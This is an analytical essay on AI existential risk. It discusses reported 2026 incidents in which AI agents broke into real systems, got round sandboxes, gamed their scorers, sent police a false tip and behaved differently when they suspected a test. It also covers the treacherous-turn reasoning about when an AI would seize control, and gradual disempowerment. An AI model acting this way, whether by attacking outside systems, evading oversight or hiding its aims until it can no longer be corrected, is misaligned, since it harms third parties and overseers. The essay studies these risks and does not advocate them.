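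In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models had entered real companies' systems during hacking exercises. The same outside partner had built all the exercises. The models were told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. Each model worked alone, whereas the OpenAI agents had encouraged each other.

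Anthropic is most concerned about Claude Mythos 5, which published malicious software in a public code library. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. Throughout, it wrote that it was in a simulation. Anthropic later showed other copies of the model the same evidence one piece at a time, and they judged that 79% of it came from real systems. The original had clearly recognised only about 1% as real. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning, meaning the model interpreted evidence in whatever way let it continue. It uses "recklessness" for the willingness to risk harm for the sake of a task. In July, Anthropic described the first three incidents as closer to operational failures. It now thinks it relied too heavily on what the models said they believed.

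To find out what would have stopped the models, Anthropic restarted the runs partway through and changed what the models saw. Hints that the internet was real made Mythos 5 more likely to admit that it might do harm, but not less likely to proceed. It gave up its original plan only when Anthropic told it outright that the system was real, and even then it looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of runs. A reminder of which targets it was allowed to attack stopped it 90% of the time when it had just read the reminder, and 40% of the time when it had read it three steps earlier.

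Claude Opus 4.7 identified its target as a real company but treated its actions as permitted. In reruns, it acted against the target about 69% of the time. This rate fell to 23% when a notice on the system prohibited access, and to zero when the operator prohibited it.

In the other two incidents, the models showed some willingness to stop. An early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally made its task impossible and tried eight times to abandon it. A fault in the test prevented this, and the model later broke into a stranger's machine. An internal research model ended its attack when it recognised the name of a real company. That may have been luck, because only 5.5% of reruns from the same point ended that way within ten steps. But when Anthropic offered this model, soon after its original target had gone offline, an approved way to give up, it took the offer every time.

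Anthropic found no evidence that any of the models had goals beyond the assigned task. A later search of 481 million transcripts found no other incident of similar or greater severity. For a newer model, Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports misbehaviour in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs and says that it served the user's task rather than any independent goal. The company is judging its own products, though it has given METR wide access for an independent investigation.

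### How much training can change

If bad training produces this behaviour, better training should reduce it, and there is some evidence that it does. Before releasing Mythos 5, Anthropic dropped some exercises that rewarded the model for accepting failure when a task was impossible, partly because it suspected they made the model lazy. It now considers dropping them a mistake. When it resumed training from an intermediate version of the model, using a wider range of these exercises, the average score for biased reasoning was 2.8 on a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better, compared with about 4.1 for the released model.

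Another experiment used a variant of Claude Opus 4.8 that Anthropic's researchers had deliberately trained to exploit badly designed rewards. They put this variant and eight ordinary models in a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack. The variant attacked in 38% of runs, while none of the ordinary models attacked. This is good evidence that habits learned from faulty rewards can lead to much more serious misconduct.

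Newer models have also behaved better. In simulated hacking tasks that had no solution within the rules, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. Anthropic also gave the models ordinary programming tasks that they could complete only by getting around the limits of a simulated sandbox (an isolated computing environment). Mythos 5 tried to get around the limits in 59% of runs, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none.

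A drop of this size counts against the idea that more capable AI will inevitably try to gain more access than people have given it. But Opus 5's 15% rate still matters for an agent that often has the opportunity to do so. With 20 opportunities and an independent 15% chance each time, the probability that it would try at least once is 1 − 0.85^20, or about 96%. Better results may also partly reflect models recognising that they are being tested.

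### Lasting goals or reckless pursuit of a task

An agent that pursues a task recklessly may break rules to complete it, but has no reason to continue once the task is over. An agent with a lasting goal would keep pursuing it even after people cancelled the task or assigned a different one. Either might steal a password, so the theft does little to distinguish them. Observers can learn more from what an agent does when people release it from its task.

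The evidence about Claude mostly points to recklessness. Opus 4.7 obeyed an explicit prohibition, the early version of Opus 4.6 tried to stop, and the research model gave up when it was allowed to. OpenAI's agents are harder to interpret. Some put effort into other agents' tasks, or even sacrificed their own chance of success for them, which looks more like pursuing a goal that lasts beyond any one assignment. However, OpenAI found that the tendency to attack infrastructure in these tests could fall more than a hundredfold when it used the instructions and software of its public product. If the agents had a lasting goal, their pursuit of it depended heavily on their setup.

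The agents may also have had a lasting goal of getting high scores. Many thought a lot about the scorer, and some kept looking for ways to fool it long after they had the right answer. In ordinary work, an AI with this goal would look like a diligent employee, because doing the job well is usually the easiest way to score well. If it became powerful enough, it would have a reason to take control of the scoring and of the people who decide what counts as success.

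If reckless pursuit of tasks explains the incidents, they still support the premise that AI systems will seek power in unintended ways, since Carlsmith's argument doesn't require systems to want power for its own sake. The danger would be easier to manage, because developers could set clear limits, remove impossible tasks and reward agents for giving up. Lasting goals would be much more worrying, because a system that had them might behave well until people could no longer stop it. The lower rates of misconduct in newer models would then be weaker evidence of how those models would behave later. The incidents of 2026 don't show that any model wanted lasting control over people, so the strongest of Thorstad's claims remains an extrapolation.

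The difference between the two explanations shrinks as tasks become longer. An agent told to break into one program has a goal that lasts a few days. If a company told an agent to keep it ahead of its competitors for twenty years, the agent would have a reason to gather resources and avoid shutdown throughout that time, even if it had no goals of its own.

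## Could mistakes be corrected in time?

If the agents of 2026 were merely reckless, developers can treat their misconduct as a fault and fix it. Carlsmith's fifth premise, that power-seeking grows until it disempowers nearly everyone, is true only if these fixes fail or come too late. Sceptics doubt that this will happen, because people have made many other dangerous technologies safe by studying what went wrong.

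### How flying became safe

Between 1968 and 1977, one airline passenger was killed for every 350,000 boardings worldwide. Between 2018 and 2022, it was one for every 13.7 million, according to Arnold Barnett, a statistician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The risk fell by a factor of 39, halving about every nine years.

Much of this improvement came from accidents. In 1954 two Comets, the first jet airliners in regular service, broke up over the Mediterranean within three months. The British authorities grounded the fleet. Engineers then put a Comet's fuselage in a water tank and raised and lowered the pressure to imitate repeated flights, until the metal split from fatigue. Designers of later jets allowed for such fatigue. In 1977 two jumbo jets collided on a foggy runway in Tenerife, killing 583 people, after one captain began his take-off without clearance. Airlines responded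 by training junior officers to challenge their captains, and controllers adopted stricter wording.

Aviation could learn from its accidents because even the worst crash left almost everyone alive to apply the lessons. Investigators could examine the wreckage and flight recorders, and regulators could ground an aircraft until its makers had fixed it. A cracked fuselage also behaves the same way whether or not anyone is inspecting it.

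Learning from failure is much more dangerous if some failures are permanent. Suppose engineers needed to learn from 50 accidents to make advanced AI safe, and each accident had an independent 1% chance of leaving humanity unable to recover. The chance of at least one unrecoverable accident would be 1 − 0.99^50, or about 39.5%.

### The one-chance argument

Some writers are more pessimistic. Swoboda and colleagues note that if superintelligent AI poses an existential risk, humanity probably gets only one chance to respond correctly. The usual reason given is that an AI, unlike an aircraft, might foresee the correction. A system whose goals its developers would reject has reason to behave well for as long as they can retrain it or switch it off. Good behaviour also earns it more trust and wider access. Once it can defeat any attempt at correction, it no longer has a reason to pretend. Bostrom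 calls this change in behaviour a treacherous turn. Developers would see a long run of good results followed by one disaster, and would have no chance to apply the lesson to the next model.

For this to happen, the system must have lasting goals that conflict with what people want, and the incidents of 2026 are weak evidence of such goals. It must also judge its chances of success well from the start. A system that overrated itself would act too soon and fail, and people would then know about the problem.

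Even a system with good judgement might not wait until it is likely to succeed. Suppose an AI cares only about taking control, and would have a 90% chance of success if it lasted another two years. If it has an 80% chance of lasting that long with its goals intact, waiting gives it a 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% chance of success, so it should act now only if its present chance is higher. But developers replace their models every few months. If its chance of lasting two years is 10%, waiting gives it only a 9% chance of success, and it would do better to act today with a 15% chance. Most attempts with odds that low would fail in public. The one-chance argument is therefore stronger for systems that expect to stay in use for years, or that expect their successors to share their goals.

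The argument also assumes a sharp threshold, with no useful warnings below it. If systems could do serious but limited harm for a long period first, people could learn from that harm. But Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists a possible sudden change in relevant abilities and tendencies with scale as one limitation of its own safety case. The blogger thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, has a similar worry about tests of whether AI could help make biological weapons. Each new model does a little better than the last, and he doubts the tests would reveal a real jump before it came.

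OpenAI disclosed that models before the one in the Hugging Face attack had met the same obstacle in the sandbox and given up, according to *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), an analysis by the Institute for Security and Technology, an American research group. The threshold was therefore not completely sharp, because there was a harmless stage that somebody could have observed. But nobody acted on what the earlier models had done, and a later model got through.

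Sienicki and Sienicki express the general problem as a gap:

G = C(AI) − C(control)

C(AI) is the ability of AI systems to do things that matter, and C(control) is the ability of developers, governments and technical safeguards to understand, monitor and interrupt them. The gap, G, widens whenever capability grows faster than control. Nobody can calculate G, because neither quantity has an agreed unit. Sienicki and Sienicki add that the gap may still leave a safe margin while it widens, or may already be unsafe even if it stays constant. They also note that control can fail long before AI surpasses people at everything, if enough systems of limited ability make important decisions.

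### The checkpoints argument

The opposite view is that people will have many chances to intervene. Swoboda and colleagues call this the Checkpoints for Intervention Argument. Before a superintelligence could destroy humanity, people would have to

- build it,
- give up control of the resources it runs on,
- automate the whole economy,
- let it get hold of weapons of mass destruction, and
- fail to switch it off.

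At each of these checkpoints they could decide otherwise, so they are able to prevent the catastrophe.

Pinker's advice about a malevolent, tamperproof doomsday computer is not to build one. Blake Richards and three colleagues argued in the magazine Noema in 2023 that a superintelligence would preserve people because it would need them to supply energy and chips, much as people need plants to make oxygen. Butler expected machines to be kind for nearly the same reason in 1863. In 2016 Eric Schmidt, then chairman of Google's parent company, asked whether people wouldn't notice and turn the computers off if an AI was trying to wipe them out. By 2023 he was warning of existential risk, though mainly from malicious users.

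Swoboda and colleagues doubt that any check would work once a superintelligence exists. It could make money on financial markets, impersonate people, and break into military networks. Before anyone tried to turn it off, it could have copied itself to many places or become so entangled with banks and power grids that shutting it down would do great damage.

This criticism depends heavily on the definition of superintelligence, which includes being far better than people at planning and persuasion. The later checkpoints are much more useful against systems closer to human ability. For example, during hacking exercises run in 2026 by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It invented online identities to pressure the person who maintained the project. According to IST, the maintainer recognised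 the attempt and refused the code, though a more persuasive agent might have succeeded.

Swoboda and colleagues think the decision whether to build a superintelligence is a more promising checkpoint. But people would have to recognise that they were about to build something dangerous, and then agree not to build it. Recognising the danger could be hard, because models have gained abilities that their developers did not predict, and methods for examining a model's inner workings can produce plausible but wrong explanations. Swoboda and colleagues also doubt that developers would agree to stop, pointing out that none of the leading ones joined the six-month pause that the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning group, called for in 2023. That evidence is now out of date, because OpenAI and Anthropic both held back some of their work in 2026.

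Even if every checkpoint came in time, the argument would have another weakness. It concludes that people are able to stop, but they might be able to stop at all five points and still not do so.

### Why developers might go ahead anyway

A company that releases a risky system keeps the profit but shares the danger with everyone else. Suppose a release would earn $10 billion but add a 0.1% chance of killing everybody. A company worth $1 trillion would lose $1 billion of its own value on average, so the release looks profitable. If we value each of the world's eight billion lives at only $1 million, the average loss to the world is $8 trillion, or 800 times the profit. The directors would die too, which should make them more cautious than this calculation implies, but they may believe that a rival will take the same risk if they don't.

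Cappelen and colleagues regard this rivalry as a central obstacle to stopping, because if one developer holds back, the others still pose a risk. They add that many engineers enjoy making systems more powerful for its own sake, and that people will find it harder to do without the next version as they build AI further into their lives and businesses.

A simple game shows how rivalry works. Companies A and B both want to be first with a product worth 100 units, and each can be careful or hurry. If they make the same choice, each has an even chance of winning. A company that hurries alone wins 90% of the time. After a catastrophe nobody gets the prize and both companies suffer a loss, so A's average result is

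(1 − risk) × A's chance of winning × 100 − risk × loss

| Choices | Risk of catastrophe | A's result if the loss is 100 | A's result if the loss is 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both are careful | 2% | 47 | 43 |
| Only A hurries | 15% | 61.5 | 31.5 |
| Only B hurries | 15% | −6.5 | −36.5 |
| Both hurry | 20% | 20 | −20 |

If the loss is 100, A does better by hurrying whatever B does. B is in the same position, so both hurry and get 20 each, although they would have got 47 each by both being careful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Promises don't help, because each company gains by breaking them. In this example, a fine of 27 units for hurrying would make care the better choice in every case.

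If the companies think a catastrophe would be worse, with a loss of 300, A now prefers to be careful if B is careful. It still prefers to hurry if B hurries, because most of the risk is there already and A would also lose the race. With these figures, A should be careful only if it is at least 59% sure that B will be. That is not very demanding with one rival, but with five, each must be about 90% likely to be careful for the chance that all five will be to reach 59% (0.9^5).

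Governments that restrain their own companies face the same problem with other states. The model leaves out much, including lawsuits, reputation and companies' ability to retaliate in later dealings. But it shows that a race can happen even when every participant would prefer a slower one, and that being able to check what rivals are doing may be enough to stop it if all participants take the danger seriously.

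### Models that suspect a test

Developers can correct a fault only if their tests find it. O'Brien, in *Evaluation Awareness*, describes how models increasingly detect that they are being tested and sometimes respond by hiding an ability or appearing more cooperative than they are. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that similarly recognised an emissions test and cut pollution during it, but engineers had deliberately programmed the software to do so.

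In one AISI test, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. A model can consider this possibility without believing it or acting on it. Anthropic's figures come closer to measuring an effect on behaviour. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal states reviewed transcripts, and a judge scored whether awareness of a test had shaped a choice. The judge found good evidence of this in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32 to 36% for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) complains that the company doesn't say how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

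Both matter a great deal. Suppose a model misbehaves 1% of the time when it suspects a test and 10% of the time when it doesn't. If it suspects 96% of tests, the testers will measure

0.96 × 1% + 0.04 × 10% = 1.36%

The measured rate of 1.36% is correct for ordinary work if the model is just as suspicious there as in tests. If it never suspects a test in ordinary work, the true rate there is 10%, more than seven times as high. Estimating the true rate therefore requires knowing how often the model suspects a test when there isn't one, and the 96% figure doesn't measure that.

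It is also uncertain whether suspecting a test makes models behave better or worse. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reports experiments by Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI. Models did more covert harm when researchers removed their awareness of the test and less when they added it, as the one-chance argument predicts. In Anthropic's cybersecurity incidents, though, Mythos 5 attacked real systems while insisting that it was in a simulation. Suspecting a test seems to make a model behave better when it thinks somebody is judging its conduct, and may make it behave worse when it thinks its victims aren't real.

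### What changed after the incidents of 2026

In 2026, the slowest part of correcting a mistake was often noticing it. On 18 July Claude Haiku 4.5, which was making up and performing example tasks on random web pages, sent the Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved murder. Its instructions prohibited several kinds of action, but not filling in forms. Anthropic found the tip 72 days later, on 28 September, and told the police nine days after that, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* (2026). The police, whose website had filed the tip as spam, called the delay unacceptable.

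A more serious case took longer to become public. SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’* reports that Anthropic disclosed only in September that an early version of Opus 4.6 had broken into a stranger's machine in January. If the abilities that matter double every six months, models become about 2.5 times as capable during an eight-month delay like this one. By the time investigators learned of the event, the developer would already have replaced the system involved.

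Once companies knew about a problem, they acted much as an airline would. OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) concedes that the company had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. Anthropic paused its hacking tests and built a monitor that blocks an attempted escape before the action runs and alerts a human. It also asked outside testers to make sure that every task is solvable, and to tell models not to use the internet instead of telling them they have no access, which may be false. AISI likewise stopped its riskiest hacking tests after its own incident. It tightened internet access and introduced live monitoring, and by 1 October it could resume most testing, as it explains in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*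 (2026).

After finding the police tip and similar cases, Anthropic tightened its limits on live internet access in internal evaluations until it can show that its safeguards are reliable. ANI's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* adds that the company's new blocking tools stopped all the reported cases. That is a fairly easy test, since the company already knew what those cases looked like.

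Anthropic also describes a correction that fell short. By the spring of 2026, it was creating training environments faster than it could check them for flaws that reward cheating. It froze all changes for about a month in April and found problems in more than 10% of the environments. Human reviewers still dismissed some correct warnings as false alarms, and Anthropic suspects that the flaws it missed contributed to the summer's incidents. This is a small example of capability growing faster than control, even at a company trying to prevent that.

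Investigation of AI incidents is still much weaker than in aviation. According to IST, METR said its review of the Hugging Face attack would be brief and would not look for root causes. IST also found that the level of detail varied from one disclosure to the next. A US congressional committee asked OpenAI for a briefing, and several state attorneys general told the company to preserve its records. The Insider's *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве* reports that in October the Trump administration ordered AI companies to notify victims and deal with such incidents.

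Cappelen and colleagues suggest that an accident is likely to stop AI development if it is large, AI clearly caused it, and a small adjustment would not have prevented it. Size is not decisive, since the Three Mile Island accident of 1979 injured nobody and still held back American reactor building, while air pollution kills about seven million people a year without a general ban on the devices that cause it. AI clearly caused the incidents of 2026, but they did little damage. IST found that in all of them some safety filters were off, nobody was monitoring the agents live, and there was a route to the internet. Developers can change all three conditions without giving up more powerful models, so one would expect them to make repairs rather than halt, which is mostly what happened.

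The repairs also dealt with agents that hid their actions badly or not at all. The repairs are good evidence that companies can correct visible mistakes within weeks of noticing them, but much weaker evidence that companies could correct a system that conceals its aims. Live monitoring and better isolation should also make concealment harder, though.

The incidents also delayed some development. In September OpenAI paused training and testing of its strongest models to work on safety and security. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI did so at a "real competitive cost" and without knowing whether its rivals followed comparable standards. Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Companies in a strict prisoner's dilemma would have done neither, so the version of the game in which trust matters may describe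 them better. Lawsuits and bad publicity had also made rushing less attractive, and a pause of weeks sets a company back much less than an open-ended one.

In November both companies asked for common rules. *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development* (do Rosario, 2026) describes Jakub Pachocki's call for limits that no developer would cross until researchers could monitor AI better. On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, took up the idea and proposed measuring capability partly by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*, they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Pachocki admits that perplexity is hard to compare between companies. On 4 December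 Jared Kaplan of Anthropic published his company's figures, but warned that the measure is easy to game.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants a law instead. It would let public agencies or licensed testers block the training or release of a model, and a developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to build its successor. The delay would give people time to find problems before the next model arrived, though it would have been too short to uncover the January break-in. So far American companies have only an agreement to police themselves, which they signed with President Trump in September. Trump called it "morally binding", according to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, and he opposes broad restrictions on AI development.

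## The range of outcomes, from large welfare gains to extinction

A pause in AI development gives people time to find faults, but it also delays any benefits AI would bring. Whether a pause is worthwhile depends on how good or bad the possible outcomes are. Many fall between large welfare gains and extinction, and people disagree about which of these count as existential catastrophes.

### Which outcomes count

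The table applies two standards to seven outcomes. Bostrom and Ord ask whether humanity has permanently lost most of its potential, whereas Cappelen and colleagues ask only whether people have largely died out or lost their autonomy.

| Outcome | By Bostrom's and Ord's standard | By Cappelen and colleagues' standard |
|---|---|---|
| Great gains in health and wealth | No catastrophe | No catastrophe |
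| Modest change | None, unless progress stops there for good | No catastrophe |
| Disaster followed by recovery | No existential catastrophe | No existential catastrophe |
| Permanent rule by a few people | Existential, if they waste most of what the future could hold | Existential only if everyone else loses their autonomy |
| Comfortable life under permanent AI rule | Disputed | None, if people still run their private lives |
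| Permanent suffering on a vast scale | Existential | Existential only if people lose their lives or autonomy |
| Extinction | Existential | Existential |

Rule by a few people could become an existential catastrophe through value lock-in, in which the values of whoever holds power at some moment become permanent. This could happen even if the rulers were not cruel. If the governments of 1700 had been able to lock in their moral views, slavery would still be legal.

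Tyrannies have ended partly because they depended on people. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, point out that even autocrats have needed citizens to work, pay taxes and fight, and so needed at least their acquiescence. AI that could do all this would remove that need, and it could keep enforcing a ruler's orders after his death. Suppose a regime has a 2% chance of falling each year, so that it lasts 50 years on average. If AI police and soldiers cut that chance to 0.02%, it would last 5,000 years on average. Nobody knows, however, whether a machine could follow an order faithfully for that long in circumstances its author never imagined.

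A future full of suffering could be worse than extinction. Factory farming shows that an economy can cause suffering on an enormous scale even though hardly anyone wants it. The victims of a future system might be people, animals or, if machines can suffer, the machines themselves. A single figure for existential risk does not distinguish between extinction and vast suffering. For example, if a good future is worth 100, extinction 0 and a future of vast suffering −100, replacing a 2% chance of extinction with a 1% chance of a good future and a 1% chance of vast suffering would halve the risk of existential catastrophe but leave the expected value unchanged.

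### Living well under rulers nobody can remove

The most disputed case is one where AI systems rule forever, nobody can remove them, and everyone lives well. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith is 95% confident that permanently disempowering nearly all humans would be an existential catastrophe if it happened as he describes. Cappelen and colleagues would not count disempowerment as one if it left people in charge of their private lives, though they invite readers to substitute another definition and note that a stricter one makes doom less probable. If Carlsmith lowered that 95% to 50% because he expected half of all such takeovers to leave people comfortable, his overall estimate of the risk would fall from about 5% to 2.7%.

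People disagree partly because they imagine different kinds of AI rulers. Carlsmith's premise concerns systems that have seized power against their makers' intentions and done more than a trillion dollars of damage in the process. Such systems seem unlikely to look after the people they rule. People who had deliberately handed power to well-tested systems would have better reason to expect to live comfortably.

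The word "disempowerment" also has several meanings. According to *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), the philosopher Adam Bales distinguishes three notions of it in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (2024) and argues that many of them could fall well short of an existential catastrophe.

Whether it would be an existential catastrophe for people to live comfortably under an AI's control depends on what humanity's potential consists of. If it is the welfare people could enjoy, there is no catastrophe as long as the AI gives them most of it. If it includes governing themselves, they have lost something important however well they live. Kulveit and colleagues hold that humanity would lose an enormous amount of potential if it could no longer direct resources toward its own goals, even if the quality of life never fell below today's.

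People could also live comfortably and still lose a great deal of welfare. Suppose AI keeps everyone at the living standard of a prosperous family in 2026 and spends the other 99.9% of a vast economy on its own goals. Most people alive now would be better off, but humanity would lose nearly everything it could have gained. Someone who cares only about welfare should therefore call this a catastrophe too.

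Permanent AI rule looks much less acceptable if the systems might become neglectful or cruel, because people could not remove them. If the chance of such a change were 1% each century, the chance of it happening within 10,000 years would be 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. People who govern themselves also make terrible mistakes, but they can undo some of them.

### Decisive and accumulative risk

Most accounts of an AI takeover have one dramatic turning point. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls this kind of risk decisive and contrasts it with accumulative risk, in which smaller harms from many AI systems gradually weaken society until a shock it would once have survived causes a permanent collapse.

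| Step | Decisive risk | Accumulative risk |
|---|---|---|
| How it starts | One misaligned superintelligence pursues its goal | Many AI systems each do limited harm |
| How it spreads | The system reaches almost every part of the economy and infrastructure | Each harm spreads through the institutions most closely connected to it |
| Why it grows | Every resource the system gains helps it gain more | Harms make each other worse, and society gets less able to repair itself |
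| How it ends | The system abruptly overwhelms all opposition | A triggering event causes a collapse from which nobody recovers |

Kasirzadeh illustrates accumulative risk with a story set in 2040. AI has filled public debate with convincing fakes, criminals have hijacked household devices to attack infrastructure, and governments watch everyone. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control over 70% of the world's wealth. Then a cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets crash and riots spread, and people who no longer trust any source of information cannot agree on how to respond. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

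The story plausibly describes how a blackout could turn into a worldwide disaster, but it does much less to explain why humanity would never recover. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that earlier civilisations collapsed without ending humanity's prospects. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and gives the example of Covid-19, which began in one region and disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that harm now spreads quickly, but poor evidence that the damage would be permanent, because the world economy recovered, partly through the same connections, which also carried vaccines.

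Most of the danger in this scenario is general technological risk. People misuse AI for propaganda and surveillance, and companies adopt it too fast. If any one of the AI systems had behaved differently, the result would have been much the same. Kasirzadeh compares the process to the build-up of greenhouse gases and nuclear weapons. She recommends central control of the most advanced AI for decisive risks and a network of oversight bodies for accumulative risks. These bodies would watch for combined harms, as financial regulators do.

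### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues describe how humans could lose control without a takeover or a sudden crash. They observe that economies, cultures and states serve human interests fairly well, partly because people steer them deliberately, for instance by voting and choosing what to buy. A less visible reason is that none of these systems could run without human work and thought. In the United States, about 60% of national output pays for labour and about 70% is consumer spending, so companies need people both as workers and as customers.

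If AI did people's work better and more cheaply, wages would shrink and human customers would matter less. A state that lived on taxes from AI profits would have less reason to educate its citizens or listen to them. Culture has also depended on people, since an ideology that destroyed its followers used to die out with them. AI systems could keep spreading such an ideology after its followers were gone.

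Humans could lose control of the world's affairs even if no AI system seeks power. A company that requires human approval for every decision loses business to one that doesn't. Students stop training for professions they expect AI to take over, which makes employers more likely to turn to AI. This could happen without any single system ending up in charge. Carlsmith makes the comparison with chimpanzees, who have no say in the world's affairs although no single human or institution rules the world.

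Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative form, people may get richer while they lose influence. If the economy grew fortyfold while people's share of income fell from 100% to 5%, they would be twice as rich but control only a twentieth of all spending. In the absolute form, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until many people cannot afford necessities, even though the world is very rich. Kulveit and colleagues think this could end in extinction.

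Kulveit and colleagues argue that even if people notice the danger, they may not be able to stop it, because the pressures reinforce each other. Voters might demand laws to protect human jobs, but companies that profit from replacing workers could use the money to influence both the laws and the voters. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues include feedback that makes the danger worse but none that holds it back, so in their accounts society slides towards catastrophe without serious opposition. People also react to what they expect. If depositors believe a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and cause it to fail. In the same way, fear of advanced AI might set off mass movements and conflict before such AI exists, a break that Jedlička calls a social singularity.

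History gives evidence both for and against societies' ability to hold back harmful developments. Carlsmith notes that societies have refrained from human cloning, mainly for ethical reasons, and that nuclear weapons have spread less than he would have predicted in 1950. But scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and began to form a consensus on it in the 1980s, and climate change is still getting worse. Gradual disempowerment looks more like climate change than like cloning, because many people would gain from each step. A strike works only while employers need the strikers, so resistance has the best chance early on, when there is still little disempowerment to resist. Resistance might also lead to violent conflict, which could itself do great harm.

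Gradual disempowerment is less clearly specific to AI. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classes gradual loss of control as unintentional and caused by many agents. Every system involved might be aligned with its user, which is why Kulveit and colleagues say that aligning individual systems is not enough. Like the railway timetables of 1914, the process arises from competition that pushes everyone towards a result few of them want.

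Although this risk has structural causes, its result is specific to AI. Railways could not have produced it. A mechanical loom replaces a weaver's hands, but its owner still needs people to manage the mill and buy the cloth. Only a technology that can do nearly all human thinking could make people unnecessary in every role at once. The catastrophe would be machines making the decisions that people used to make. No single choice by an AI system matters, but the systems' choices matter collectively. If all the systems declined to take over decisions that people could not later take back, the outcome might be very different.

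### Jones's model of growth and extinction

If advanced AI went well, it could cure diseases and end poverty, so deciding not to build it would also lead to deaths. According to notes on a talk at the Princeton Bendheim Center for Finance (2023), the economist Charles Jones thinks AI differs fundamentally from nuclear technology because it combines a risk of extinction with enormous potential benefits. Nuclear technology also has benefits, such as electricity, but reactors and bombs are different machines. Jones thinks the dangerous AI systems are probably the same ones that could raise living standards most.

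Jones built a model of this choice in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), a working paper, and a journal published it as *The AI Dilemma* (2024). In the 2023 version, society decides for how many years, T, to use a powerful AI. Each year of use raises consumption at a rate g and carries a probability δ of killing everyone. Expected welfare is then

e^(−δT) × (N/ρ) × u(c₀e^(gT))

The first factor is the chance of surviving T years. N is the number of people, ρ is the rate at which society discounts the future, c₀ is present consumption, and u(c) is the welfare a person gets each year from consuming c, with being dead counted as zero.

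To decide when to stop, society compares the growth from one more year of AI with the lives it puts at risk. Let v be the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. Another year of AI is worthwhile as long as

δ × v < g

American estimates put the value of a 40-year-old's life at about $10 million. Spread over 40 more years, that is $250,000 a year, or about six times average consumption of $40,000. Jones supposes that AI would raise consumption by 10% a year. If the extinction risk is 1% a year, the expected loss is equivalent to 6% of consumption, which is less than the 10% gain, so society should develop AI. If the risk is 2%, the loss rises to 12% and society should never start. Jones chose these risks only as illustrations.

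As people get richer, they have more to lose. With a 1% annual risk, they should stop when v reaches 10. How soon that happens depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses value.

| γ | Years of AI use | Consumption afterwards | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times today's | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times today's | 2% |

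When γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of welfare, so people can always gain a lot more by getting richer. When γ is 2, welfare has a ceiling, and on Jones's figures an average American is already at 6 out of a maximum of 7. Even infinite wealth would raise that person's welfare by only a sixth, so it makes little sense to risk everybody's life for that gain.

In a second version, people face a single risk of extinction when they adopt AI, but AI may also lengthen lives. The highest risk worth taking is

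δ* = 1 − (welfare without AI / welfare with AI if people survive)

Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. The table gives the highest acceptable risk for three kinds of benefit.

| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption at once | 10% growth and half the mortality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93.4% | 57.2% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

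When γ is 2 or 3, living longer justifies far more extinction risk than unlimited wealth does. Jones discounts the future by 1% a year plus the death rate, so if AI halves the death rate from 1% to 0.5%, the total discount falls from 2% to 1.5%. A steady level of welfare is then worth a third more, and a 25% risk of extinction would cancel the gain (0.75 × 4/3 = 1). The figures in the table are a few percentage points higher because of growth.

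These results depend on treating a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of people. Jones acknowledges that many people consider the chance of extinction worse, which would lower the acceptable risks. He also leaves out the possibility that spending on safety might make it sensible to wait.

### The cost of delay

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) asks when to launch superintelligence if only the people now alive count. About 170,000 people die every day, many of them from diseases that a superintelligence might cure. Bostrom compares the decision to a heart patient's choice about a dangerous operation, rather than to Russian roulette, because doing nothing is also eventually fatal.

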